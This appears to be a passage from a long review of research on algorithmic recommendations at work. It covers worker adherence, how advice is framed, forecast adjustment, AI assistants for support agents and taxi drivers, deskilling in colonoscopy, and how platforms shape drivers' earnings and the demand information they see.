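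Ma and colleagues avoid the second error by recording what people did after each recommendation. But they assume that the records are representative and that people's responses stay the same. The second assumption conflicts with the trust models, in which every recommendation can change the response to the next. Their method also adds random noise to protect individual records, and too much noise leads to worse recommendations. Even with 3.2 million simulated records for each of the five recommendations, they had to trade privacy against accuracy.

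A platform can estimate adherence more accurately by randomly varying some recommendations where a bad one would do little harm, and by calculating adherence separately for each kind of recommendation. It should then check whether the plan still beats the baseline if adherence is, say, 10 or 20 percentage points lower than estimated.

### Recommending what workers already do

A system can achieve perfect adherence by recommending whatever each worker was about to do, but its recommendations would then add nothing. Several of these methods partly do this. The trust-aware bandit discards every option the worker does not already trust, and Cai and Zhang assume that a best option is among those that remain. If a driver trusts two zones worth $10 and $9 an hour and has never considered a third worth $14, the algorithm will drop the $14 zone and recommend the $10 one.

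The fleet method of Brar and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Its variance penalty becomes a bonus when the driver would choose a zone more than half the time anyway, because suggesting that zone makes the driver's movements more predictable. The method also counts expected passengers, which limits the effect, but a platform that gave too much weight to predictability would recommend the zones drivers already usually choose.

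Recommending the baseline is sometimes right, as it is for the driver who would probably leave the airport queue. The adherence-aware plan recommends it because the alternative would earn less, not to please the driver. A platform could check whether it is merely repeating workers' habits by hiding some recommendations at random, as described earlier. To find options workers would come to trust, it could suggest unfamiliar ones where a failure would do little harm, such as a zone two minutes away.

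None of the fleet, bandit or rest-break methods described here has yet shown a gain in a real workplace. The closest field evidence is the Alibaba experiment, which adjusted a single recommendation for each package and did not model trust. A ride-hailing platform could run a stronger test by randomly assigning areas and periods to ordinary or adherence-aware recommendations. The test should compare passengers served and drivers' earnings after costs, as well as adherence.

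## Presenting a recommendation

An organisation can present a recommendation as an exact instruction or a general rule. It can also add reasons, ask for the worker's own view, or mark the cases where the worker probably knows more than the system. Some of these choices lead workers to follow more recommendations, while others help them choose which ones to follow.

The difference matters because a company that compares screens by adherence could choose the worse one. Worker A in the earlier example follows 75% of 800 right recommendations and 75% of 200 wrong ones, and so makes 650 good decisions out of 1,000. If a new screen raises both figures to 85%, adherence rises by ten points and A makes 710 good decisions. If a different screen leads A to follow 85% of the right recommendations but only 35% of the wrong ones, adherence stays at 75%, but A makes 810 good decisions.

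### One tip for a virtual kitchen

Many jobs involve a long series of connected decisions, and few workers could remember a complete plan for all of them. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) tested whether one short tip could help. Starting in summer 2020, participants were paid to play an online game in which they managed a kitchen that had to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The three virtual staff, who worked at different speeds, had to chop, cook and plate the meat for each burger, in that order.

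| Steps needed | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players learn these speeds only by assigning tasks. If the server is free and the only burgers available need cooking, the player can either have the server cook one, which takes 12 steps, or leave the server idle until a burger is ready to plate. Perfect play takes 20 steps with all three staff. Without the chef, it takes 34 steps and requires the server, who cooks slowly, to cook two of the four burgers.

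To find useful tips, Bastani and colleagues first recorded games by 355 people who had no advice. They also trained a computer player by reinforcement learning and used it to estimate Q, the value of making a particular assignment in a particular situation and playing perfectly from then on. They could then replay the recorded games and score each possible tip:

gain from a tip = total over all decisions of [Q(action under the tip) − Q(action the player took)], averaged over games.

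A tip changes what a player does only where it applies and the player did something else. Suppose the chef plated two burgers in one game, and using someone else would have saved three steps the first time and one step the second. The tip "Chef should never plate" then gains four steps in that game. A tip that would change ten decisions without saving any time gains nothing. The algorithm picks the tip with the largest gain, assuming that players follow it and that this hardly changes the situations they face.

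Bastani and colleagues compared this tip with two others. One came from a simpler algorithm, which picked an action that was common in perfect play, whether or not it saved much time. The earlier players chose the other by voting for the most helpful tip from a list of 13 or 14, which included the first algorithm's choice.

The main experiment randomly assigned new players to one of the three tips or no tip. In the fully staffed version, 1,317 people played three rounds. In the understaffed version, 1,011 people played two rounds with the chef and four without. The table gives the average number of steps in the final round, as reported in Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

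| Source of the tip | Tip with full staff | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | | 23.9 | | 37.8 |
| Main algorithm | Chef should never plate | 23.0 | Server should cook twice | 37.1 |
| Simpler algorithm | Chef should chop once | 24.0 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.4 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.1 | Server should cook once | 37.6 |

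(The paper's main text gives 22.5 steps, not 23.0, for the main algorithm's tip with full staff.)

In both versions, the main algorithm's tip closed roughly a fifth of the gap between playing without advice and playing perfectly. It also helped more people play perfectly. With full staff, 35% did so, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without the chef, 19% did, compared with less than 1% in the other groups. Players without a tip took about three understaffed rounds to reach the average that players with this tip achieved in their first.

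Players who were told that the server should cook twice also became more likely to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Both are part of perfect play, though neither was in the tip. Players who were told that the sous-chef should plate twice did not work out the rest, and on average they were slower than players with no tip. Plating comes late, and the tip did not address cooking, which was causing the delay. Like the driver who goes to the airport but leaves the queue, these players followed one step of a good plan without the other steps that made it worthwhile.

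These averages leave out almost half of the people who started the understaffed version. The reasons included failing attention checks and not finishing within 45 steps, so a tip that badly confused weak players could look better than it was.

### Why players rejected good advice

In Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, players followed the most useful tip less often than a less useful one. In the understaffed kitchen, 24% to 48% of players followed the main algorithm's tip, while 83% to 88% followed the tip from earlier players. Players did not know where their tip came from, so algorithm aversion cannot explain the difference. In a pilot with 90 people, telling players that the tip came from an AI algorithm made no clear difference to adherence or results.

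Part of the gap reflects what players did without a tip. Many players who got no tip also had the server cook once, so a tip to do so could achieve high adherence without changing much. The tip was also wrong, because following it made it impossible to finish in 34 steps, but Lee and Sinchaisri point out that a player could still finish in 35. A slightly worse plan that most people can carry out may be the better recommendation for a beginner.

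Lee and Sinchaisri read survey answers from 247 players who had received the tip about cooking twice. Some treated it as a rule, some as a hint, and some ignored it until their own ideas failed. One asked whether chopping counted as cooking. In a follow-up with 60 new players, 65% agreed that finding the tip counterintuitive had kept them from adopting it at some point. Bad results when they tried it put off 57%, the same share were put off by worries about pay, and 47% had trouble working out how to apply it.

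In the first two understaffed rounds, players who said they intended to follow the tip were not significantly more likely to do so. A fuller tip might have helped them, such as one telling the server to chop one burger and then cook two in a row, as in perfect play. This is still short enough to remember, and it also specifies when the server should cook. The experiments did not test it.

### Exact instructions or general rules

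A system that advises on every decision can give exact instructions, but the worker may learn little from them. *Algorithmic Advice* (Sinchaisri, 2026), a talk on work with Philippe Blaettchen, describes two laboratory experiments on this trade-off. Participants drove a simulated electric car through uncertain traffic and decided at each exit whether to charge and how much. Each minute of driving used 1% of the battery. Leaving the road added 30 minutes plus charging time, which grew faster than the amount charged. Running out of power added 300 minutes.

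One road segment took 15 minutes to drive, plus 5 to 20 minutes of traffic, so a driver needed a 35% battery charge to be sure of reaching the next exit. The exact advice was "You should charge 35%." The broad advice was to charge just enough for this segment. Where it was best to charge for two segments at once and avoid a stop, the broad advice was to do that instead.

The first experiment had 102 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They played two rounds without advice, three with it and two more without. In the rounds with advice, people followed exact advice more often than broad advice and performed better with it. In the last two rounds, 76% of those who had received broad advice kept to the best strategy, compared with 55% of those who had received exact advice. The broad group also tended to perform better in these rounds, most clearly in complex traffic and on a longer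 route, but Sinchaisri calls this difference in performance only suggestive.

The two percentages may overstate the advantage of broad advice, because people can only keep a strategy they have already used. Suppose 80% of the exact group and 60% of the broad group used the best strategy while they had advice. If 55% and 76% of these people kept it, 44% of the exact group and 46% of the broad group would still use it afterwards, which is almost no difference.

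A second experiment, with 400 participants from the recruitment site Prolific, tested how far the learning carried over. Some people later drove the same short route and then a version of it with different traffic, which changed the best places to charge. Others moved to a long route they had never seen. Broad advice improved performance on the altered short route, but not on the long one. This fits Sinchaisri's model, in which a general rule has no advantage if the task stays the same, helps if the task changes moderately, and stops helping if the new task is too different.

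Half of the participants received a reason with each recommendation. For example, the advice to charge for one segment came with the explanation that charging is faster when the total charge is small. With reasons, the exact and broad groups performed equally well after the advice ended. Reasons also raised adherence in both groups, and participants followed broad advice with reasons as often as exact advice without them. In this game, adding a reason to an exact instruction kept its immediate benefit and removed its later disadvantage.

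Sinchaisri argues that people learn by working out how to turn a rule into an action. One piece of evidence is that adding "assuming worst-case traffic" to the broad advice did not improve on the plain broad advice, even though it makes the right charge easy to calculate. But the result with reasons suggests that people can also learn from reading an explanation. Reasons may carry over to a new task because they explain why to charge a certain amount, while the added phrase just helps people calculate it.

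Whether a workplace should give instructions or reasons depends on how often workers will have to decide without the software. Exact instructions are enough for a courier whose app rarely fails, but a shift manager whose software often goes down needs to understand the reasoning. The experiment did not test whether reasons help people notice a bad recommendation or persuade them to follow it, because the charging advice was always the best available.

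### Designs that raise adherence

Employers who want more adherence often pay for it or point to what successful colleagues do. Bastani and colleagues tested both approaches in another experiment with 1,496 players in the understaffed kitchen. All of them received the tip that the server should cook twice. In the first two understaffed rounds, one group earned the maximum bonus for following the tip, however long they took, and another read that most of the best players had adopted it. A third group got both the bonus and the message. A fourth saw the easier tip, "server should cook once", in the first of these rounds.

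| Change from the tip alone, final round | Adherence | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | +18 points | 0.4 |
| Payment and message | +13 points | 0.01 |
| Message | +8 points | No clear change |
| Easier tip first | No meaningful change | Not reported |

Adherence stayed higher after the payments stopped, but the effect on results was small. Bastani and colleagues conclude that raising adherence may not improve performance, because players also have to fit the tip into the rest of their plan.

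The extra followers may have benefited about as much as expected, but the figures are too imprecise to be sure. The algorithm had estimated that adopting the tip would save the average player about 1.8 steps, so even perfect adherence could not have saved much. At that rate, 18 extra followers in every 100 players would reduce the average by only 0.3 steps, slightly less than the payment achieved. The combined treatment should have saved about 0.2 steps and saved almost none, but luck could account for a difference of that size.

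Letting people adjust a recommendation can also raise adherence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly.

Letting workers adjust a forecast can help even if their adjustments don't improve it. Suppose a shop's software forecasts sales of 100 sandwiches and the manager can change the figure by up to 5. If the manager's instincts are poor, each adjustment adds at most 5 to the error. That is a small loss if the manager would otherwise have ignored the forecast and been wrong by 40. But if the manager knows that a school trip will buy 40 extra sandwiches, the limit blocks most of the correction. A tight limit therefore suits cases where workers rarely have information the software lacks.

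Hedged wording for gig drivers and the use of workers' own forecasts in the vending-machine algorithm, both described earlier, also raised reliance or adherence. This does not mean that workers became better at choosing when to follow recommendations.

A company that tests several wordings or tips and keeps the one workers follow most often could easily end up with advice like "server should cook once", which was popular but ruled out the best result.

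### Designs that help workers choose when to follow

When a recommendation is a number, many people settle on a compromise between it and their own estimate. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice-weighting when the compromise uses the same weight every time:

final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate,

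where w stays constant whether or not the person knows something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose the shop manager also orders soup. The software forecasts 100 portions each of sandwiches and soup, and the manager expects 140 of each. The manager expects to sell more sandwiches because of the school trip, but has no extra information about soup and has misread last month's sales.

| | Sandwiches | Soup |
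|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's forecast | 140 | 140 |
| Average of the two | 120 | 120 |
| Actual sales | 140 | 100 |

The average is wrong by 20 for both products because the manager has relied too much on the algorithm for sandwiches and too little for soup. No other constant weight would reduce the total error. With w = 0.8, the manager orders 108 of each, and the errors of 32 for sandwiches and 8 for soup still add up to 40. Encouraging the manager to trust the algorithm more, or less, would only move the error from one product to the other.

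Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this habit in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They tended to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In one experiment, participants' error fell by 25% when they learned which information the algorithm used, though not how it used it. Knowing the inputs helps a manager decide when to adjust a recommendation. If the software already allows for busy Saturdays, a manager who adds 40 sandwiches because it is Saturday counts the same customers twice. If the inputs don't include school trips, the manager knows to adjust for one.

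The third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's figure only for their private information. Error fell by 34%. With this approach, the manager would start from 100 for both products, add 40 sandwiches for the school trip and leave the soup order at 100, and both orders would be right. The question on the screen changes from "What do you think sales will be?" to something like "What do you know that the forecast leaves out, and by how much will it change sales?"

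The same question also improves the information a company collects from its workers. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking only for an adjustment based on what they alone know. They proved that the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and experiments with students and online workers supported this. If the manager reports a forecast of 140, the company can't tell how much of it comes from the school trip and how much from misreading the sales records. If the manager instead reports an adjustment of 40 for the trip, the sales records are left to the algorithm, which processes them consistently.

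The advantage is larger when people make more errors in using information the algorithm already has, and smaller when they make more errors in judging their private information. A manager who knows about the trip but has no idea how many children are coming won't gain much from either method. This also suggests changing the common practice of asking workers for a full forecast before they see the recommendation. That forecast is useful for measuring their baseline policy, but workers may then average it with the recommendation.

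These methods depend on workers recognising when their information is valuable, and many overrate what they know. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they doubted the AI. Telling such people again how accurate the system is would not address this overconfidence, so it might help more to show them how often their own overrides were right.

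Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that the best division of labour is for the AI to decide the cases where it is confident and for people to decide the uncertain ones, with full access to the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way rather than from showing people the predictions. At work, letting the system decide turns a recommendation into an assignment, so it calls for the same checks as any other limit on overrides. It would also be risky where workers' private information matters most in cases the system is confident about, such as an ordinary order on the day of the school trip.

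A milder alternative is to leave the decision with the worker and either flag the cases where the system is weak or show no recommendation in those cases. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023) proposes a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person. In the Friday and Tuesday example, the app could make no suggestions on Tuesdays, when the driver's own choices work better. A driver who followed every suggestion would then get the best result available, without having to learn when to distrust the app.

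Less frequent advice might also protect workers' own skills. Sinchaisri describes a pilot in which 60 undergraduates chose where to park a food truck and received advice at a low (10%), medium (50%) or high (90%) rate. The low-rate group followed 98.5% of its advice, compared with 84.7% for the high-rate group, and earned more after the advice ended (14.1 against 11.1 in the game's units). But frequent advice affected far more decisions, since at these rates participants would follow about 76 recommendations in every 100 decisions, compared with about 10 for infrequent advice. The pilot varied only the frequency of advice, so it did not test whether saving advice for the cases where the system is strongest works better than giving the same amount at random.

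## Effects on productivity

A recommendation system makes workers more productive if the good recommendations they follow save more than they lose by following bad ones and by considering all of them. If every case comes with one recommendation, the average gain in minutes per case is

The effect of algorithmic recommendations on productivity can be measured as the average number of minutes saved per case. Workers save time when they follow good recommendations and lose time when they follow bad ones. The average saving is the total time saved minus the total time lost, divided by the number of cases, less the time spent considering each recommendation.

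Suppose a support agent handles 100 chats that would normally take ten minutes each, and software suggests a reply for each. Following the suggestion would save two minutes in 70 of the chats and add two minutes to the other 30. The agent follows 25 good suggestions and five bad ones, which saves 50 minutes and loses ten. Reading all 100 suggestions, at six seconds each, takes another ten minutes, so the net saving is 30 minutes out of 1,000, or 3%. An agent who followed 30 suggestions at random would have the same adherence rate but would typically follow 21 good ones and nine bad ones, saving only 1.4%.

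### Offering recommendations and following them

In the 30 chats where the agent followed a suggestion, doing so saved 37 minutes out of 300, or about 12%, compared with a 3% saving from offering the suggestions. An employer deciding whether to buy the software needs the 3% figure. The 12% figure doesn't show what would happen if the agent had to follow every suggestion, because 25 of the 70 rejected suggestions were bad. Following all 70 would save only about 5% in those chats.

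*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated both effects in a field experiment at Alibaba from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The company randomly gave 2,895 customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, while another 3,045 worked without it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. Those with the assistant could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

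| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column estimates the effect of using suggestions in every chat instead of none. Access raised use by about 25 percentage points, so the effect of use is roughly four times the effect of access. (The time estimates are on a logarithmic scale. In ordinary percentages, 32.3% is nearer 28%.)

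This calculation assumes that the assistant has no effect on agents when they ignore it. In the earlier example, dividing 3% by the adherence rate of 30% gives 10% instead of 12%, because the agent also spends time reading suggestions they reject. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated fifth of agents averaged 7.7 seconds to adopt or reject a suggestion, and the highest-rated fifth averaged 6.4 seconds. But Ni and colleagues found no significant effect on agents who had the assistant and never used it, so the error from this assumption is probably small.

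Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem, about 36 seconds on average, by only about three seconds. It shortened the whole chat, which lasts nearly eight minutes, by only about six seconds. Customers were happier but just as likely to come back with the same problem, probably because the assistant did not change which solutions agents were authorized to offer.

### Who gains from suggested replies

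The gain was larger at an American company that sells business software. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents there, most of them in the Philippines. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. As at Alibaba, agents could ignore or edit the suggestions. Agents received the assistant at different times, and the main results are observational comparisons between those who had it and those who did not yet have it.

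Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by speed, success in solving problems and customer satisfaction before agents had the assistant. Agents with less than a month in the job also gained the most, while those with more than a year gained nothing in problems solved per hour. Agents with the assistant performed as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six.

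The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Its suggestions could therefore help weaker agents adopt good practices, but they offered less that was new to the top performers. The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores once they had the assistant. They may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves.

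At Alibaba, the assistant's effect differed more between weak and strong agents. Access to it raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. The top agents' customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. These agents used the assistant least, in 18% of chats compared with 39% for the lowest-rated, so Ni and colleagues doubt that they relied on it too much. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer. This may have disrupted a routine that already worked well, although the experiment did not vary how agents divided their attention.

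The size of these differences is uncertain. The overall gain was only 0.04 points, which is hard to reconcile with such large gains among the weakest agents. Unusually low or high ratings also tend to move back towards the average even without new software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this in their data and found no strong sign of it.

Agents in the American company's study followed 38% of suggestions on average. Those who followed the smallest share in the first month, under 20%, raised their rate by more than half within five months, while those who followed the largest share stayed just above 50%. Agents with more than a year's experience began at 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the two groups' rates converged after five months.

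Productivity rose by about 10% for the fifth of agents who followed the fewest of the assistant's suggestions in their first month, and by close to 25% for the fifth who followed the most. Following suggestions may have caused the difference, or agents may have followed more of them because the suggestions suited their work better. The agents who followed the fewest at first later followed more, which they would have had little reason to do if they had been right to ignore the assistant. But rising adherence doesn't prove that following more suggestions was a good idea, because the most skilled agents also increased their adherence, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their work.

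The assistant used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so the 15% figure is a poor estimate of a current model's effect. The strongest agents might also learn more from a better model.

### Drivers with demand forecasts and maps

Less skilled taxi drivers also seem to gain most from software that predicts where passengers will be. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, analysed observational data from a free trial of an app in Yokohama, Japan, in December 2019. The app suggested routes to drivers where they were likely to find a passenger. The data cover 520 drivers and 62,309 searches for a passenger.

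Kanazawa and colleagues estimated that the app shortened drivers' searches for passengers by 5.1%. They compared each driver's searches with and without the app, and adjusted for the district, date and hour. Drivers could switch the app on or off, and used it in only 5% of searches. They tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce, so searches with the app took longer on average (15.6 minutes, compared with 11.7 minutes for the rest).

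The study measured skill by how quickly drivers had found passengers in the previous two months. The app shortened searches by 7.4% for the least skilled third and by 6.1% for the middle third, though the second figure could be due to chance. For the most skilled third, the estimated effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the evidence that skilled drivers gained less is weaker than the averages suggest.

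With the app on, the less skilled half of drivers followed 62% of the suggested routes and the more skilled half followed 64%, so differences in adherence do not explain the pattern. The skilled drivers may already have known where to look, in which case the app often suggested routes they would have taken anyway.

Drivers spent about 58% of their working time searching, so a 5.1% reduction in search time would save about 3% of working time if they always used the app. They used it so rarely that the trial saved only about 0.2% overall. Of the 520 drivers, 319 never tried it, and almost half of these were in the less skilled group that stood to gain. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have been too small to notice. For less skilled drivers it was about one minute per search, and search times vary by much more than that.

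If every driver used the app, they would compete for the same passengers and the gain might shrink, as in the simulated fleets described earlier. Passengers could still wait less, and might take more taxis as a result.

Navigation apps can also let more people do the job. In *Deskilling technology affords work amenity, increases labor supply*, Ong and Png (2025) asked ride-hail drivers in Singapore to choose between hypothetical jobs with and without a map app, at different rates of commission. The app raised participation in work by 8% among less skilled drivers and 4% among more skilled ones. Less skilled drivers were also willing to give up more of their earnings for it.

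Ong and Png then ran a field experiment with 50 drivers, some of whom could use a map app while driving to a set destination. The Strategic Management Society's *Deskilling tech levels the job market for ride hail drivers* dates the research to July and August 2024 and reports that the drivers wore heart-rate monitors and completed an anxiety questionnaire. Both measures suggested that drivers with the app were less stressed, and the less skilled drivers benefited most. A company that measured only trips per hour would miss this effect. It would also overlook people who took the job only because they could use the app. These drivers might lower the average speed while increasing the total number of trips.

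### When workers receive their tasks from software

In all of these studies, workers could decline the software's recommendations, so the results do not show what would happen if an employer enforced them. Forcing Alibaba's best agents to use the assistant in every chat, for instance, could lower their ratings further.

Skilled workers can gain most when software decides which work reaches them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing field experiment by Jia and colleagues with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. A chatbot first screened out customers who weren't interested, which left the agents with harder cases. Skilled agents gained most, while less skilled agents took longer to finish. The longer times partly reflect the harder cases, so they don't necessarily mean the agents had become worse at selling.

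Workers may also respond to who or what seems to be distributing the work. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day field experiment that tested this at an Alibaba warehouse. Half of the pickers scanned a barcode to get their lists from a machine that appeared to distribute them by algorithm. The other half received their lists from a person. The same rule determined both groups' lists, which were assignments rather than recommendations.

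Pickers who thought an algorithm had distributed the lists picked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. They also rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations. This is a large difference, since one standard deviation is enough to move someone from the middle of a typical group to about the top sixth. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with different workers gave similar results.

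According to UCLA Anderson Review, the main experiment took place in 2019 with 50 pickers and nearly 4,500 lists. Pickers who cared more about fairness had larger productivity gains, which supports the explanation that they worked faster because they felt fairly treated. Before the experiment, pickers had taken printed lists from a pile on a table. Neither group did this during the experiment, so the algorithm may have encouraged pickers, or the person handing out lists may have discouraged them. If the person discouraged them, a company could get the same benefit by going back to the pile.

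The experiment measured the effect of an assignment's perceived source, not its quality, so an employer with a better algorithm could not count on a further 16% gain, and an employer with a worse one could lose more than it gained. In Peru, for example, analysts finished fewer cases on time when an algorithm actually replaced managers in distributing them.

### Lost skill, attention and independent judgement

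A system that raises output now could lower it later if workers lose the skills they need when the system fails. The best measurements of this skill loss come from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI advises doctors on where to look rather than which task to do next, but hospitals record results with and without it.

In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The Polish study covered 1,443 procedures but was observational, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

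*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
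| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. Their detection rate afterwards appears higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctors performed the procedures. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. For them, the trial rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate, though not a smaller one. The trial also has limited data on some of the inexperienced doctors, since three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after they stopped using AI.

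Support agents at the American software company seem to have kept some of what they learned from the assistant. When it broke down, they still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it, and the improvement was greater the longer they had used it. Agents who had followed many suggestions improved most, while those who had followed few showed no improvement during outages. This may be because agents who try a suggestion see how the customer reacts and can use the same approach later. However, outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and the outage data cover speed but not whether the agent solved the problem.

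Experiments outside work give more reason for concern. Liu, Christian and Dumbalska ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). People did better with AI, but once they lost it they did worse and gave up more often. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant understood the code less well, were worse at finding errors and did not work significantly faster. The effect was strongest among those who used the assistant passively.

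How people use the help may explain part of the difference. A support agent who reads a suggestion and then continues the conversation is still practising the job, while a student who copies an answer gets no practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with AI assistants, concludes that supplying fewer answers may protect learning, but that helping people do better afterwards than those who never had AI is a further challenge.

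The effect of lost skill on productivity depends partly on how often people work without the system. Suppose software raises output by 15% when it works but fails 1% of the time, and during failures workers are 20% less productive than they were before they had it. The average gain is still 14.65%. The larger risk is that workers become worse at noticing bad recommendations, which could reduce output every day. Evidence from aviation suggests that people do lose this kind of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

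Automation also made pilots' minds wander more. In medicine, the researchers who ran the Polish study warn that continuous use of AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it, Scientific American reports. Their study measured detection rates, not motivation, so this is only a possible explanation. Ni and colleagues also cite Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, which found that people often made less effort as the AI improved. If so, a better system could lead workers to miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

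The system may also stop improving. The American company's assistant learned from top agents' chats, but those agents increasingly sent its suggestions instead of writing their own replies. Later versions would then be learning partly from the suggestions of earlier ones and would have fewer new solutions to copy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this as a long-term risk but found no sign of it during their study. Agents who received the assistant later, and so started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who received it earlier.

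An employer can watch for these long-run problems by continuing to hide some recommendations at random, where that is safe. If workers do worse over time on the cases without recommendations, they may be losing skill. Their decisions in these cases also give the system training data that its recommendations did not influence.

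## Effects on earnings, autonomy and fairness

A recommendation can raise a company's output and still leave the worker who follows it worse off. A ride-hailing platform earns a commission on each trip, while drivers pay for fuel and use their own time to reach passengers. Suppose moving to another zone costs a driver $5 and gives them a 20% chance of an extra trip, which would pay the driver $12 and the platform $4. On average, the platform gains 80 cents from the move and the driver loses $2.60.

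Drivers can also have good reason to refuse a recommendation when the platform's forecast is right. Suppose ten idle drivers are in a zone where three passengers want rides, and the app correctly forecasts six requests in the next zone and tells all ten to move there. If they all go, each has a 0.6 chance of a trip, but a driver who stays while the other nine go is sure to get one.

| Drivers who stay | Chance of a trip for each who stays | Chance of a trip for each who goes | Passengers served |
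|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 60% | 6 |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 7 |
| 3 | 100% | 86% | 9 |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | 9 |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 7 |

In this case, if every driver follows the recommendation, the platform and the passengers are also worse off, because three people are left without a car. The forecast is accurate, but the recommendation doesn't account for how many drivers receive it. Drivers can't see that number, so staying is risky. If five others also stay, a driver's chance of a trip falls to 50%.

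Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi (2020), in *Learn to Earn*, warn that systems which advise each driver in isolation can create surpluses of drivers when many drivers use them. Their method gives every driver in a zone the same advice unless that would send too many or too few cars somewhere, in which case it coordinates some of the drivers. It can optimize for either drivers' total earnings or the number of completed rides, and these goals can conflict. If a driver has time for either one $30 trip or two $12 trips, the $30 trip earns the driver more but completes one fewer ride.

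Even a well-coordinated plan can treat drivers unequally. If six of the ten drivers go and four stay, all nine passengers get a ride. But if moving costs $5 and a trip pays $12, the drivers who go make $7 each, while those who stay make $9 on average. The platform could make up the difference by paying $2 to each driver who moves, or by rotating which drivers it sends. Chaudhari and colleagues want recommendations to be "envy-free", which means drivers in the same place at the same time have no reason to envy one another's future earnings.

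### What platforms reveal about demand

A platform can show drivers a map of demand and let them decide where to go, instead of directing them. *Spatial Information Sharing on On-Demand Service Platforms* cites guides that Deliveroo and Grab have published to their heat maps for riders and drivers. But the platform chooses what appears on the map, and information design is the theory of how such choices influence people who know that the information is selective.

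Suppose a zone is busy on 40 evenings out of 100. A driver who goes there gains $5 if it is busy and loses $5 if it is quiet, so going is worthwhile only if the zone is more likely to be busy than quiet. Without a map, the driver never goes. If a map lights up only on the 40 busy evenings, the driver goes on those evenings and gains $200.

Now suppose the platform wants more cars in the zone, and lights up the map on all 40 busy evenings and on 39 of the 60 quiet ones. The zone is then busy on 40 of the 79 lit evenings, or 51%. It still makes sense for the driver to go, even if they know exactly how the map works. They go almost twice as often as with the accurate map, but gain only $5 in total. The driver follows the map every time, and nearly all of the benefit goes to the platform and its passengers.

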